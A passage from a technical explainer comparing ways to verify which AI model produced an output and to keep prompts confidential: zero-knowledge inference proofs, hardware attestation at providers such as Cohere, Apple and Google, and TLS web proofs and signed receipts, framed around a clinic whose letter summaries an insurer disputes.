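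Two other systems can prove models of around 30 billion parameters, the size of the clinic's. One is Sable, which Solberg published in November 2026. The other comes from Attestable, a company that announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 and used Gemma 4 31B itself as its case study. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* collects its figures. Each system ran on a single GPU:

| | Attestable | FlashProve | Sable |
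|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 4 31B | Llama 4 Maverick (400B) | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Tokens per second | 53 to 77 | about 110 | 41 to 65 |
| Longest input and output together | 16K tokens | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of a proof | 4.35 to 7.92 MiB | 18.78 MB | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it on a CPU | 0.16 to 0.65 seconds | 17 seconds | 19 seconds for 4,096 tokens |

Attestable's reported results, which the company called "alpha results", suit the clinic best. As of August 12, 2026, however, the company had not named its proof system, and it had not published a security analysis or anything that would let outsiders repeat the benchmarks. An insurer can't rely on a proof without knowing what makes it hard to forge, so the results show what may be possible, but the clinic can't yet rely on them in a dispute.

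Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that FlashProve handles a batch of 24 requests in about 220 seconds. A single request runs at 17 tokens per second, counting the prompt, so a full-length one takes about a minute. A referral letter of several thousand tokens would exceed the length limit. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default checks only one generated token, the most probable continuation of the text before it. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply by a looser criterion. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and if an operator cuts a reply short, the proof for the shorter reply is still valid.

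Sable covers more of the transaction. Its proof includes every generated token, the rule for when to stop and, at temperatures above zero, the random draws, which come from a seed the client helps determine. But its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. That doesn't matter for Gemma, whose weights anyone can download.

FlashProve hides the model's weights, but only for a limited number of requests. Hash-based systems of this kind reveal a few positions of the encoded weights with each proof, and Song explains that someone who collected enough of those positions could reconstruct the weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that each commitment takes the operator 39 minutes to make and covers about 16 million requests.

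### What a proof costs

Pogorelec puts FlashProve's overhead at 72 to 94 times the GPU time of running the model normally. Solberg reports that proving with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. FlashProve is compared with ordinary fast serving software and Sable with its own integer engine, so the two ranges don't show that Sable has lower overhead.

For a clinic, these multiples add up to a fairly small bill. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving the clinic's 11 million tokens a month would cost about $170, compared with perhaps $11 to buy the same tokens through an API. The clinic could also prove only the summaries that someone disputes. Sable's version of the model gives exactly the same output every time, so the clinic can make the proof months later from the letter and the seed, provided that it couldn't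 choose the seed to its own advantage. For an operator with millions of customers, a fiftyfold increase in computing would be too expensive to do routinely, so occasional audits are the realistic use.

Software errors are a separate risk, because a verifier with a bug might accept a false proof. FlashProve comes with computer-checked proofs, written in the language Lean, that its protocol is sound and reveals nothing about the weights. It also has a slow verifier, which is proven in Lean to accept only statements that the soundness theorem covers, and a fast verifier, which agreed with the slow one on every test proof. Pogorelec notes that the paper, the Lean version and the running code might still differ, and that nobody has formally verified the prover. A faulty prover can't make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak the weights.

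### The model in the proof is not quite the model in use

All of these proofs require arithmetic with one correct answer, which ordinary floating-point inference doesn't give. FlashProve and Sable therefore replace the model with an integer version, in which every rounding step follows a fixed rule. Attestable keeps floating point for the non-linear steps but converts the matrix multiplications to 8-bit integers.

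The integer version is a slightly different model. Solberg compared the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B on a standard collection of Wikipedia text. The most probable next token differed at 13.7% of positions, and the integer version's perplexity was 8.3% higher. With FlashProve, the most probable token differed at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. A different token isn't necessarily worse. Sable's integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

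An operator must either serve the integer version to everyone or serve the ordinary model and hope that the two produce the same text. Over half a page, they very probably won't. A clinic that wrote its summaries with ordinary software would then be unable to produce a proof for even an honest summary. Song points out that for closed models, whether a proof succeeds depends on the model's hidden intermediate results, so every refusal to provide one leaks a little about them. Over many requests, these leaks defeat the zero-knowledge guarantee.

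### Spot checks on the real computation

FlashProve-Next is Song's attempt to avoid the integer version. The operator commits to the model in the form it serves, then runs it on the usual software with added code that records the inputs and outputs of each block of computation. After the answer is finished, the operator commits to this record. A hash of the commitments determines which blocks to check, and the proof covers only those.

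For each selected block, the proof recomputes the result from the inputs that the operator recorded and checks that the recorded output is close enough to that result. Because every check starts from recorded inputs, rounding differences don't build up from one block to the next. Each block reads the stored value that the previous block wrote, so the operator can't record one output and use another.

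To judge whether a result is close enough, Song calculates a separate error limit for each operation, from its inputs and from published bounds on how much the chip and its software may round. A fixed percentage wouldn't work because when two large numbers nearly cancel, a harmless rounding error can be bigger than the result. The checks also have to cover individual operations. When Song compared whole layers, the permitted error grew so large that the check was useless. With limits for each operation, tests on five models produced no false alarms in about 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication.

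The guarantee depends on a threshold, which is 50% by default. Suppose that at least half of the computation, weighted by cost, is faulty. Each random sample then misses the faults with probability at most $\tfrac12$, and 105 samples all miss them with probability at most $2^{-105}$. Song assumes that a determined cheat can make $2^{64}$ attempts. The chance that any of them succeeds is at most

$$2^{64}\times2^{-105}=2^{-41},$$

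which is within the stated bound of $2^{-40}$, about one in a trillion.

The 315 samples are divided equally among three pools of 105: the computation on the input, the computation for the generated text, and the choice of each generated token. With a single pool, an operator could use a cheap model for an entire answer and stay far below the threshold if the prompt was much longer than the answer. For example, with a prompt of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 500, generating the answer takes only about 5% of the computation.

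Stricter thresholds need more samples. At 10%, each pool needs 691, and proving costs about 6.6 times as much.

### What gets past the spot checks

The guarantee doesn't cover cheating below the threshold. Song accepts that an operator could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every response. In practice, cheating on that scale would be hard to hide, because 105 samples would almost certainly include a fault, and one sampled fault makes the proof fail.

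Sampling can miss small changes, and a dishonest clinic would need only a small one. It could force three tokens of a 200-token summary, just enough to steer the model away from the heart operation, and let the model write the rest. Only 1.5% of the tokens would then break the sampling rule, and there is about a 20% chance that all 105 samples would miss them. Because the clinic can discard failed proofs and try again, it would need about five attempts. Full proofs like Sable's don't have this gap, because they check every token.

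Song also describes cheats that exploit the checks. For example, an operator can skip a layer and record its inputs as zeros, and the checks on the layer's multiplications pass because anything multiplied by zero is exactly zero. In one test this saved 38% of the computation, while only about 0.01% counted as faulty. Song changed the accounting so that a fault also counts against later blocks that depend on it. The same trick now counts as 38% faulty, which is still below the default threshold.

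A more elaborate version of the attack is still possible. Song estimates that an operator that blanks out the model's internal results for the prompt from layer 6 of 80 upwards avoids 92% of the work on that part of the prompt, while only about 4% of the computation is counted as faulty. Song leaves this out of scope as an exotic attack whose only purpose is to fool this system. That seems too lenient for a system meant to stop operators with money at stake, especially as nobody has measured how the attack affects the answers.

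FlashProve-Next has handled only small models in full. Song proved complete responses from Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters. The faster version took 450 seconds on a GPU and used a weaker setting, with 153 samples and a bound of $2^{-20}$. This version still lacks a proof that it is zero-knowledge. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, Song ran only a development setting with a handful of samples. For a 30-billion-parameter model, Song ran only one component of the proof, with the weights public. Checking the real floating-point computation is therefore a credible answer to the integer problem, but it is untried on a model the size of Gemma 4 31B.

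### What a valid proof establishes

A valid proof shows that the prover holds a trace in which the committed model produces this output from this input. It doesn't show which machine did the work, or when. An operator could write an answer with a small model and then run the large model over the finished text to get a trace. A full proof fails if any token differs from what the large model would have chosen under the sampling rule. If every token matches, the client has the answer the large model would have given, and the operator still had to run the large model.

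A proof also doesn't keep the prompt secret from a remote operator. "Zero-knowledge" describes what the verifier learns, and the operator is the prover. Wang states that the operator reads the prompt in clear text, as with any ordinary API. Computing on encrypted data could hide the prompt, but the operator would have to add that separate technique to the proof. Even if the operator proves every summary of the clinic's letters, its staff can still read about the patient's heart operation.

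## Attesting the machine at a remote service

The clinic could also send its letters to a remote machine that uses confidential computing. The model runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of the computer that even the operator should be unable to read or change. The hardware encrypts the TEE's memory, blocks access even from the operating system underneath it, and turns off the debugging features that would let someone watch the program run. It also signs an attestation, a report of the code that the TEE has loaded.

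Inference proofs require at least 40 times as much computation, need an integer version of the model and leave the letter readable to the operator. A TEE avoids these problems by running ordinary serving software at close to normal speed and allowing only the program inside it to read the letter. The clinic can also use models too large for its own hardware, including closed ones.

In return, the clinic has to trust chip makers such as NVIDIA and AMD, as Biderman, Narayan and Ré point out in *Mind the Trust Gap*, a 2025 article from Stanford's Hazy Research group. The promised protection is also meant to make spying by the machine's owner impractical, not impossible, according to an industry definition cited in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). An owner who can open the case may be able to attack the chip itself.

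### One request, step by step

Cohere's *Remote Attestation* documents the procedure for Model Vault Encrypted, a service from Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. If the clinic rented a similar service on AMD processors, one letter would go through these steps:

1. The remote machine starts. The platform hashes the firmware, the core of the operating system, the settings and the inference software as they load. These hashes are the measurements.
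2. Software inside the TEE generates a pair of encryption keys. The private key never leaves the TEE.
3. A small program on the clinic's own computer, called the proxy, sends the machine a nonce, which is a random number that nobody has used before.
4. The processor signs a report containing the measurements, the nonce and the TEE's public key. The signing key traces back to AMD. The GPU supplies its own signed evidence of its firmware, its driver and its security settings.
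5. The proxy checks the processor's signature against AMD's certificates. For the GPU, it relies on an NVIDIA service that compares the evidence with NVIDIA's reference values and signs the verdict.
6. The proxy compares the measurements with the values that Cohere has published for that version of the software.
7. If everything matches, the proxy encrypts the letter with the TEE's public key and sends it. The TEE decrypts the letter, runs the model and encrypts the summary. If anything differs, the proxy refuses the connection and the letter never leaves the clinic.

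Platforms often combine the measurements into a running hash. If $c_i$ is the $i$-th piece of software to load, the value after that step is

$$m_i = H(m_{i-1} \,\|\, H(c_i)),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two strings. Software can add to this chain but can't reset it. A malicious program that loads fifth therefore can't restore the value that a clean start would have produced.

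In simplified form, the processor's report is

$$R = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{chip}}(m, n, pk),$$

with the final measurement $m$, the nonce $n$ and the public key $pk$. The measurement is there because a genuine chip can run spyware. The nonce stops the operator from recording a good report on Monday, installing different software on Tuesday and replaying Monday's report. Without the public key in the report, the operator could fetch a valid report from an honest machine, give the clinic a key of its own and read everything the clinic sent.

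On Intel processors, Cohere instead uses Intel Trust Authority, a service that Intel runs, to check the evidence and issue a signed token that is valid for a few minutes. The proxy then checks the token.

The clinic might later want to show this evidence to the insurer. On AMD machines, the proxy signs a record of its own verdict, but this is weak evidence because the clinic controls the proxy. Intel's token, or the original report with the AMD processor's signature, would be better because the clinic couldn't have forged either. But both identify only the machine and its software, not the letter or the summary. The encrypted session doesn't prove what the summary said either, because the clinic holds the keys for its end and could make up a reply. The insurer would need the TEE to sign the summary together with a hash of the letter, using a key that the attestation covers.

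### What the protection costs in speed

The GPU calculates on unencrypted numbers inside its protected memory, so the calculation runs as fast as usual. The delay comes from encrypting every instruction and all the data that pass between the CPU and the GPU, which adds a roughly fixed amount of time to each step. One extra millisecond makes a four-millisecond step take 25% longer, but a 100-millisecond step only 1% longer.

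Biderman and colleagues measured this effect on an H100, NVIDIA's first GPU with a confidential mode. In batches of 4 to 16 requests, a 3-billion-parameter model ran about 28.5% slower and an 8-billion-parameter model about 4.6% slower. On average across batch sizes, the protection reduced requests per second by 22% for the 3-billion-parameter model and by 0.3% for a 32-billion-parameter model, about the size of Gemma 4 31B. Attestation added two to six seconds at the start of each chat.

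The 0.3% overhead is probably too low for a busy commercial service. Overheads rose significantly in batches of 32 or more, a size Biderman and colleagues call untypical of interactive chat. But large batches lower the cost of each request, so an operator with many customers has good reason to use them. The averages also come from short requests, with 256 tokens in and 48 out. That probably matters less to the clinic, since longer prompts reduced the overhead when the machine handled one request at a time.

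Both figures come from a single GPU. The largest models need several, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of the links between GPUs out of scope.

Checking the evidence and encrypting the messages take little time. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source system for Intel processors and H100s, adds a single-digit percentage of the GPU's processing time to each request for an 8-billion-parameter model. That figure excludes the slowdown from the hardware's own protection. Even if the total overhead for a model of the clinic's size were 10%, it would be tiny compared with the overhead of an inference proof.

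### Source code, builds and public logs

Biderman and colleagues ran their demonstration on Microsoft's Azure cloud and concede that it still required trust in Azure, because the virtual machines ran closed-source code. A client could check that the code had the expected hash, but not what the code did with a prompt, so the code could have copied every prompt to the operator and still passed the check.

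To learn anything from a measurement, somebody has to read the source code and confirm that the measured program came from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat these as separate problems. Publishing the source solves only the first, since whoever compiles the program can add something that isn't in the source. Their main remedy for the second is a reproducible build, which produces the same file, bit for bit, no matter who runs it. One party publishes the compiled program, and others rebuild it from the source and compare the two files.

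Reproducing the build is difficult because it typically has three stages: compiling the program, packing it into a container with its libraries, and turning the container into an image that the TEE can load. Each stage must produce the same output every time, and even a timestamp that one tool writes into the file can change the hash. The build tools can also be compromised. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk showing that developers had downloaded tools for building TEE programs over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have altered them.

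There is also a lot of code to read. If the TEE is a whole virtual machine, it includes an operating system, and any flaw in the system, its libraries or the inference engine can expose the letter. The clinic won't audit all this itself, so it will rely on someone else having done so. Publishing the code makes an audit possible but doesn't guarantee one. Reviewers can also miss security problems if they read the inference program but not the scripts around it. *Is private inference real yet?* found that one provider's start-up script, which the attestation did measure, gave the operator remote login.

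Even with published source and reproducible builds, an operator could prepare a second version that keeps copies, sign it as an approved release and serve it only to the clinic. A public transparency log, which is an append-only list of releases, makes this much riskier. Clients refuse any machine whose measurements don't match an entry, so the operator would have to list the second version publicly and couldn't remove it later without detection.

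Cohere publishes its approved measurements as signed releases, and a public log called Rekor records the signatures. On AMD machines, the clinic's proxy installs a release only after checking the signature that ties it to the log. Cohere says the code is open source and reproducible, so an outsider can rebuild it and compare the measurements.

### Measured code and measured weights

The machine can run a different model from the one the clinic asked for even when the attestation is valid and the code is open and contains nothing deceptive.

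Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend making the program a generic loader, because the program image is not secret and so can't contain weights that a company wants to keep private. The model's owner keeps the weights encrypted in ordinary storage, so the hosting company can store them but can't use them. When the TEE starts, the loader sends an attestation to a key server, which checks it and returns the decryption key, encrypted so that only that TEE can read it.

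The loader can run many models, and its measurement is the same whether it has loaded Gemma 4 31B or a model a tenth of the size. If the weight owner's server releases a separate key for each model, the owner knows which one is running, but the clinic doesn't see that exchange.

Cohere says the measurements cover the firmware, the kernel, the inference workload, the container policy, and the GPU's firmware and driver. It doesn't mention the model's weights. The measurements would include the weights if they were part of the workload's image, but a customer who wants evidence of the model's identity would need Cohere to confirm that they are.

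An operator can make the attestation cover the weights in two ways. It can write the expected hash of the weights into the loader, which hashes the file at start-up and stops if the result differs. Since the measurement covers the loader, it also covers the expected hash. Alternatively, the loader can add the hash of whatever it has loaded to the signed report, which suits a service with many models. Hashing 60 gigabytes takes a minute or two and is needed only once per start.

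If the operator serves exactly the files Google released, the clinic can compare this hash with the hash of those files. An operator that converts the weights to 8 bits would have to publish the conversion so others could repeat it. With a closed model, as with an inference proof, the publisher still has to vouch for the weights.

The same reasoning applies to everything else the loader reads after start-up. If the limit on prompt length arrives later from an unmeasured file, the operator can quietly lower it and cut off the page with the heart operation. Putting the limit in the measured settings prevents this. System prompts carry the same risk, but operators may want to change them too often to put them in the image.

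This doesn't weaken the letter's protection, which depends on what the code does with the text, not on which weights are loaded. An attested service can therefore give the patient good evidence of confidentiality without giving the insurer any evidence of which model wrote the summary. Most large operators present their attested services as privacy products, so customers shouldn't assume that these services also guarantee which model runs.

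### What outsiders can check at Apple, Google and OpenAI

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* introduced a service for requests too demanding for the model on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple designed the server hardware, with the security chip and start-up checks it uses in iPhones. According to Apple's text, as reposted on ComputerBase, the user's device checks the servers and encrypts the key to a request only for those whose measurements match a software release in a public log. Researchers can inspect the logged software.

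However, the attestation is only as trustworthy as the keys behind it. The security company Trail of Bits objected in *PCC* (2024) that Apple effectively owns those keys, so users get only limited guarantees. Apple could in principle certify a machine that reports false measurements, either by choice or under a court order. Cohere would need help from AMD or Intel, and from NVIDIA, to do the same. Cohere's arrangement therefore protects customers better against a dishonest operator, but it also exposes them to flaws in more companies' products.

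Apple may now be less of a special case. In a question on its developer forum, *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a developer cites reports that the service now also uses NVIDIA hardware in Google's data centres. The developer asks whether users can find out where a request ran and whether the original guarantees hold on all of the hardware. If the reports are right, Apple no longer controls every key, but the answer to the objection depends on which machine handled the request.

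Google's equivalent runs its Gemini models for features on users' devices. Google promises in *Private AI Compute* that remote attestation and encryption protect the connection. Relays run by other companies hide the user's network address from Google. As evidence, Google relies heavily on a review by NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy it hired. NCC Group assigned ten consultants and 100 person-days to the review, which covered the overall architecture, the encrypted channels and the platform for Google's own AI chips. It excluded the phone apps, which are the user's end of the connection, and the part of the system that uses AMD's TEEs.

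The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that the reviewers found timing differences in the relays that could, under certain conditions, reveal who had sent a request. Google considered the risk low because traffic from the system's many simultaneous users obscures the pattern. The review is useful evidence, but it describes the system as it was in 2025, and a user can't repeat it. Outsiders can read one part of the system, the open-source code library that sets up attested connections.

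OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers on November 25, 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that the product keeps prompts and responses encrypted in isolated hardware whose security customers can verify independently. Faisal also reports that a companion system checks for misuse. OpenAI lists the product as an alpha and has given no date for general release.

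If the verification works as described, it would be a clear improvement on zero data retention (ZDR), an operator's promise not to keep prompts or responses after answering. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) calls ZDR "a clear promise", but it gives the customer's software nothing to check. For now, only customers in the pilot can test the new system's evidence. It matters less that the product is described as "attested" than whether outsiders will be able to rebuild the software and compare the measurements, as with Cohere.

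### Attestation on other AI chips

All the speed measurements above come from NVIDIA GPUs with a confidential mode. If attestation could cover only these GPUs, it would exclude much AI hardware, including Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which run Gemini.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to include an accelerator, a chip specialised for AI calculations. In the first, native support, the accelerator decrypts data itself, keeps it in private memory and signs its own evidence, as the H100 does. The second is to attach an ordinary accelerator to a TEE on the main processor and block every other program from using it. Data then travels between the chips unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the arrangement is "not airtight" and needs further protections on the accelerator.

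Google's system is good evidence that attestation can extend beyond confidential GPUs. Google says its security hardware has also covered the TPU platform since Trillium, the sixth generation of its TPUs. Only attested programs can run on the trusted machines, and administrators can't get into those programs. The machines also check one another before they exchange data, which covers models spread over several machines. Apple's original servers, which used its own chips, are another example of attestation without confidential GPUs.

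The claim is partly true. Google describes the platform's privacy and security as "comparable to a typical TEE", which is slightly weaker than calling it a TEE. When a customer checks an H100, the signature comes from NVIDIA, which usually isn't the operator. Google, by contrast, designs the TPU, runs the data centre and publishes the model, so when it attests a TPU it is vouching for itself. The NCC Group review, which included the TPU platform, partly makes up for this. A more accurate claim would be that attestation can cover other accelerators, but confidential GPUs are currently easier for an outsider to check without trusting the operator.

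### The same model at home and in an attested cloud

sol pbc, a small company that makes a journal app called solstone, offers a fairly direct comparison between local and attested inference. The app uses a small model to organise what its users write. Most recent computers can run this model locally. For those that can't, sol pbc runs the same model on confidential hardware in Azure. jer and extro (2026), in *confidential processing*, explain what the app checks before it sends anything there.

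| | On the user's computer | On the attested machine |
|---|---|---|
| Which software runs | The open-source release that the user installed | The app compares the machine's measurements with values built into that release |
| Whether the hardware is genuine | The user has the machine at hand | The app checks evidence from AMD's and NVIDIA's chips and requires a minimum version of the processor's firmware |
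| Who can read the text on the way | It never leaves the computer | The machine signs a value derived from the encrypted session, which shows that the session ends inside it |
| What remains afterwards | The user controls the memory and disk | A cache of recent prompts stays in memory until newer ones push it out or the machine restarts |

sol pbc's app checks the remote machine more strictly than most. It verifies the GPU's evidence on the user's device, whereas Cohere's proxy relies on NVIDIA's online service. The expected measurements are part of the app, so sol pbc can't change them without visibly releasing a new version to everyone. The image has no remote login. If any check fails, the app sends nothing.

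Even so, the attested version leaves the user with more to worry about. jer and extro publish a long list of known gaps. sol pbc doesn't yet have a public log outside its own control, no independent party has rebuilt the image, and no outside firm has audited the design. The app doesn't check AMD's list of revoked certificates, so it could accept a chip that AMD no longer vouches for. Anyone watching the network can see the size and timing of streamed answers. A second cache, for pictures, doesn't keep different users' data separate.

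The evidence does not show whether a machine belongs to sol pbc or where it is. The image is public, so a stranger could run it on suitable hardware and, if the measurements matched, produce a report that passed the app's checks. The stranger would still have to divert the user's connection, and the software would still keep the text inside the TEE. But the user would be relying on the hardware to resist someone with physical access to it.

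A remote service can also pass attestation while running old software with known flaws. In November 2026, sol pbc introduced a new image because the previous one had two security flaws, one in the kernel and one in the way the model server loads media. The old image stays in service while users update their apps, and even an up-to-date app may connect to it. It passes every check because its measurements are still on the approved list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of attackers who bring back a flawed TEE program that a key server still accepts. Removing old measurements from the list promptly would prevent this, but sol pbc would then cut off anyone whose app recognises only the old image.

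## Attesting a call to a remote API

Suppose the clinic uses an ordinary API that offers neither inference proofs nor attestation. It sends the letter, receives a summary and files it. When the insurer asks where the summary came from, the clinic can produce a log of the exchange, but it could have fabricated that log. The insurer now has to allow for dishonesty by the clinic, the API's client, so it needs evidence of what the server really sent.

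### Why a saved HTTPS connection convinces nobody else

API calls travel over HTTPS, which protects them with TLS (Transport Layer Security). Each connection starts with a handshake, in which the server presents a certificate and signs its half of a key exchange so the client knows it has reached the right server. Both ends then compute the same secret keys. From then on, the sender encrypts each piece of data and attaches a tag, a short value computed from the data and a shared key. The receiver recomputes the tag to check that nobody changed the data on the way.

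The server's signature covers only the handshake, not the summary. The clinic can trust the tag on the summary because only the server and the clinic have the key, and the clinic knows that it didn't make the tag itself. The insurer doesn't know which of them made the tag. The clinic could delete the sentence about the heart operation, compute a new tag with the same key and hand over a record that passes every check.

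Cryptography added after the call can't prove to an outsider that the client's record of it is genuine. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) describes a client that saves the encrypted traffic and adds a zero-knowledge proof that it decrypts to a certain text with correct tags. The proof can be valid even if the client invented the traffic, because the client has the keys to encrypt any text. In *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026), TLSNotary, a web-proof project at the Ethereum Foundation, compares such a record to a screenshot. For the record to convince an outsider, a second party has to take part in the connection while it is open.

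### How a web proof works

In a web proof, that second party is a notary. The clinic and the notary jointly act as one TLS client, and neither has the full keys. To the server this looks like any other connection, so the API's operator doesn't have to change anything. Combining DECO's handshake with the signing step in TLSNotary's *Introduction*, one call goes like this:

1. The clinic contacts the API's server. The clinic and the notary complete the handshake together, and each ends up with a share of the session keys.
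2. The clinic writes its request, which contains the letter. The two parties jointly prepare the encrypted request without showing the notary the text, and the clinic sends it.
3. The server returns the encrypted summary, and the clinic commits to the data it received.
4. Only now does the notary release its share of the key for the tags, which the clinic uses to check the response.
5. The notary signs the commitment and the server's identity.
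6. Months later, the clinic gives the insurer the signed record and reveals whichever parts of the exchange it chooses.
7. The insurer checks the notary's signature and the server's certificate, and checks that the revealed text matches the commitment.

The clinic has to commit to the response before it receives the key share. If it had the whole key first, it could forge a response and commit to that.

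The joint handshake works because the key exchange can be split into a sum. The server, the clinic and the notary each pick a secret number, $s_S$, $s_C$ and $s_N$, and multiply it by a public value $G$. The clinic adds the notary's result to its own and sends the server the total, $s_C G + s_N G$. The server multiplies this by its own secret:

$$Z = s_S(s_C G + s_N G) = s_C(s_S G) + s_N(s_S G).$$

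With $G=5$ and secrets of 3 for the server, 4 for the clinic and 6 for the notary, the server computes $3\times50=150$. The clinic computes $4\times15=60$ and the notary computes $6\times15=90$, which add up to the server's 150. In real TLS, $G$ is a point on an elliptic curve, and nobody can feasibly compute $s_S$ from $s_S G$.

The two parties still have to turn $Z$ into TLS keys without either learning $Z$. They use multi-party computation (MPC), which lets several parties compute a result from private inputs without revealing them to one another. MPC is slow because the parties have to process the calculation as a circuit of simple logic gates. In DECO, the circuit for this step has 779,213 AND gates.

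Much of this work was for blockchains. A smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain, can't open a web page, so it needs someone to supply outside data it can trust. TLSNotary is more than ten years old, and TLSNotary (2025) lists the MPC handshake among its key innovations. Zhang and colleagues objected in 2019 that TLSNotary worked only with outdated versions of TLS and let the notary see the data. DECO fixed both problems. TLSNotary's developers rebuilt their system in 2022, and its notary no longer sees the text. According to *πCreds* (2026), several such systems, which the industry calls zkTLS, are now in production.

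### What the insurer has to see

The clinic's request contains its API key, and anyone with that key could run up charges on the clinic's account. Selective disclosure lets the clinic hide the key and reveal the rest of the request.

Hiding parts of the exchange also makes deception possible. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Bob, who wants to prove that he has $5,000 in the bank. Bob sends customer service a message containing the text "balance": $5000, opens his list of messages in the same session and reveals only that fragment. The bank's server did send those characters, but Bob wrote them himself, so they aren't evidence of his balance. DECO prevents this by also proving where the fragment appeared in the structure of the response.

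A language model makes such tricks even easier, because it can repeat whatever the user gives it. The clinic could write its own summary, ask the model to repeat it word for word, and hide the request. The web proof would be valid, because the server would have sent the summary. The insurer should therefore insist on seeing the whole request except the API key, or on a proof that the hidden parts contain only the letter.

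If the clinic reveals the full request, the insurer also learns that the whole letter reached the server, but the operator could still have cut off a page before passing it to the model.

### Trusting the notary

Together, the notary and the clinic have everything an ordinary client has, so they could collude to forge a conversation. A web proof therefore fully convinces only the notary, which knows that it didn't cheat, and everyone else has to trust the notary's signature.

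The insurer could solve this by running the notary. It would then have to be online for each of the clinic's calls, but it would not see the letters. It could also require signatures from several independent notaries, so the clinic would have to corrupt most of them. Grigor and colleagues also suggest splitting the notary's role among several organisations, none of which could sign alone. The TLSNotary project considers this split stronger but not yet practical.

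A notary has to take part during the call, so the clinic has to notarise all 100 letters every day in case an insurer asks about one of them. With an inference proof, it could wait for a dispute before generating the proof.

### What notarising a letter costs

TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) measured a one-kilobyte request with a two-kilobyte response. With MPC, the whole process took 14.5 seconds on a cable connection, 10.4 on mobile 5G and 3.6 on fibre. Most of the delay on slow lines comes from uploading about 30 megabytes to the notary before the handshake starts.

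The clinic's letters are much longer, at roughly 20 kilobytes of text each. In its documentation, TLSNotary estimates that the client uploads 25 megabytes per session, plus 10 for each kilobyte it sends to the server and 0.04 for each kilobyte it receives. For one letter and a two-kilobyte summary, this gives

$$25 + 10\times20 + 0.04\times2 \approx 225 \text{ megabytes}.$$

That takes 90 seconds at an upload speed of 20 megabits per second. A hundred letters a day would occupy the connection for two and a half hours, which is possible but a nuisance.

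*Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) announces a faster TLSNotary mode, in which the notary relays the encrypted traffic between the clinic and the server and keeps a copy that it can't read. The clinic has the full keys, as in an ordinary connection. Afterwards it proves in zero knowledge that its handshake secret produces the keys that fit the recorded traffic. The same small request took 1.6 seconds on cable instead of 14.5. A request with a 51-kilobyte response took 2.6 seconds on a fast simulated connection.

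In this mode the insurer also has to assume that no attacker controls the network between the notary and the server, because an attacker who did could redirect the connection to a fake server. The connection also reaches the real server from the notary's internet address rather than the clinic's, and some services block addresses that belong to data centres.

Web proof tools are still at an early stage. TLSNotary has released a first beta, which supports TLS 1.2 but not the newer TLS 1.3, and PSE, the Ethereum Foundation lab that develops it, has paused work on TLS 1.3. If an API provider switched off TLS 1.2, its customers could no longer use TLSNotary with that API.

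### Letting a TEE make the call

A TEE proxy replaces the joint computation with trusted hardware. The clinic sends its request to a program inside a TEE, which calls the API over its own TLS connection, reads the answer and signs a record of both. The TLS keys stay inside the TEE, so the clinic can't forge the traffic. The insurer uses an attestation to check which program signed the record. The design goes back to Town Crier, a 2016 system that fetched web data for smart contracts.

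The TEE proxy is almost as fast as a direct call, but it reads the letter and the API key in plain text, so the hardware has to keep them secret. Grigor and colleagues consider this a stronger requirement than computing correctly, because an attacker may be able to spy on a TEE without being able to change what it does. Zhang and colleagues note that several TEEs can outvote one that gives a false result, but a single broken TEE is enough to leak the data.

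Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money for cryptocurrency, has to check that users have made their payments. In 2026 it switched from web proofs to a TEE in Amazon's cloud for this check, which now takes less than a second instead of about thirty. TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026) accepts that the change made payments harder to fake. Peer alone used to hold the key that signed the results, but Amazon's system now releases the key only to attested code.

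However, the user's login token and the full response from the payment service are now unencrypted inside the TEE, while under the old system they stayed on the user's device. Peer considers the privacy guarantees identical. TLSNotary, which admits that it isn't neutral, has the better argument, since the old guarantee didn't depend on Amazon's hardware. TLSNotary also points out that the thirty seconds came from older software.

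The two approaches can be combined by running the notary inside a TEE. The notary still has no access to the text, and the hardware makes it harder for whoever runs the notary to sign a false record. Grigor and colleagues found that this lengthened a 32-message session by about 12%, from 136 to 152 seconds. For medical letters, keeping another party from reading them is worth that small delay.

### Receipts signed by the provider

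All these methods work without the API operator's cooperation. It would be simpler if the operator signed its answers, and *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a format for this. The client adds a field to its request to ask for a receipt. The server answers as usual and attaches a signed statement containing a hash of the request and a hash of the answer. The client can include a nonce to guard against replayed receipts.

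Many APIs send an answer in small chunks as the model writes it. For these, AEX links the hashes into a chain:

$$c_i = H(c_{i-1} \,\|\, h_i),$$

where $h_i$ is the hash of the $i$-th chunk and its position, and $c_0$ depends on the request. The server signs the last value. If someone drops, changes or reorders a chunk, the value no longer matches.

A company that relays requests may legitimately change them, for instance by adding instructions. Under AEX, the company signs a receipt that links the hash of the original request to the hash of the changed one. The client can then see that a trusted intermediary changed the request, though not necessarily what it added.

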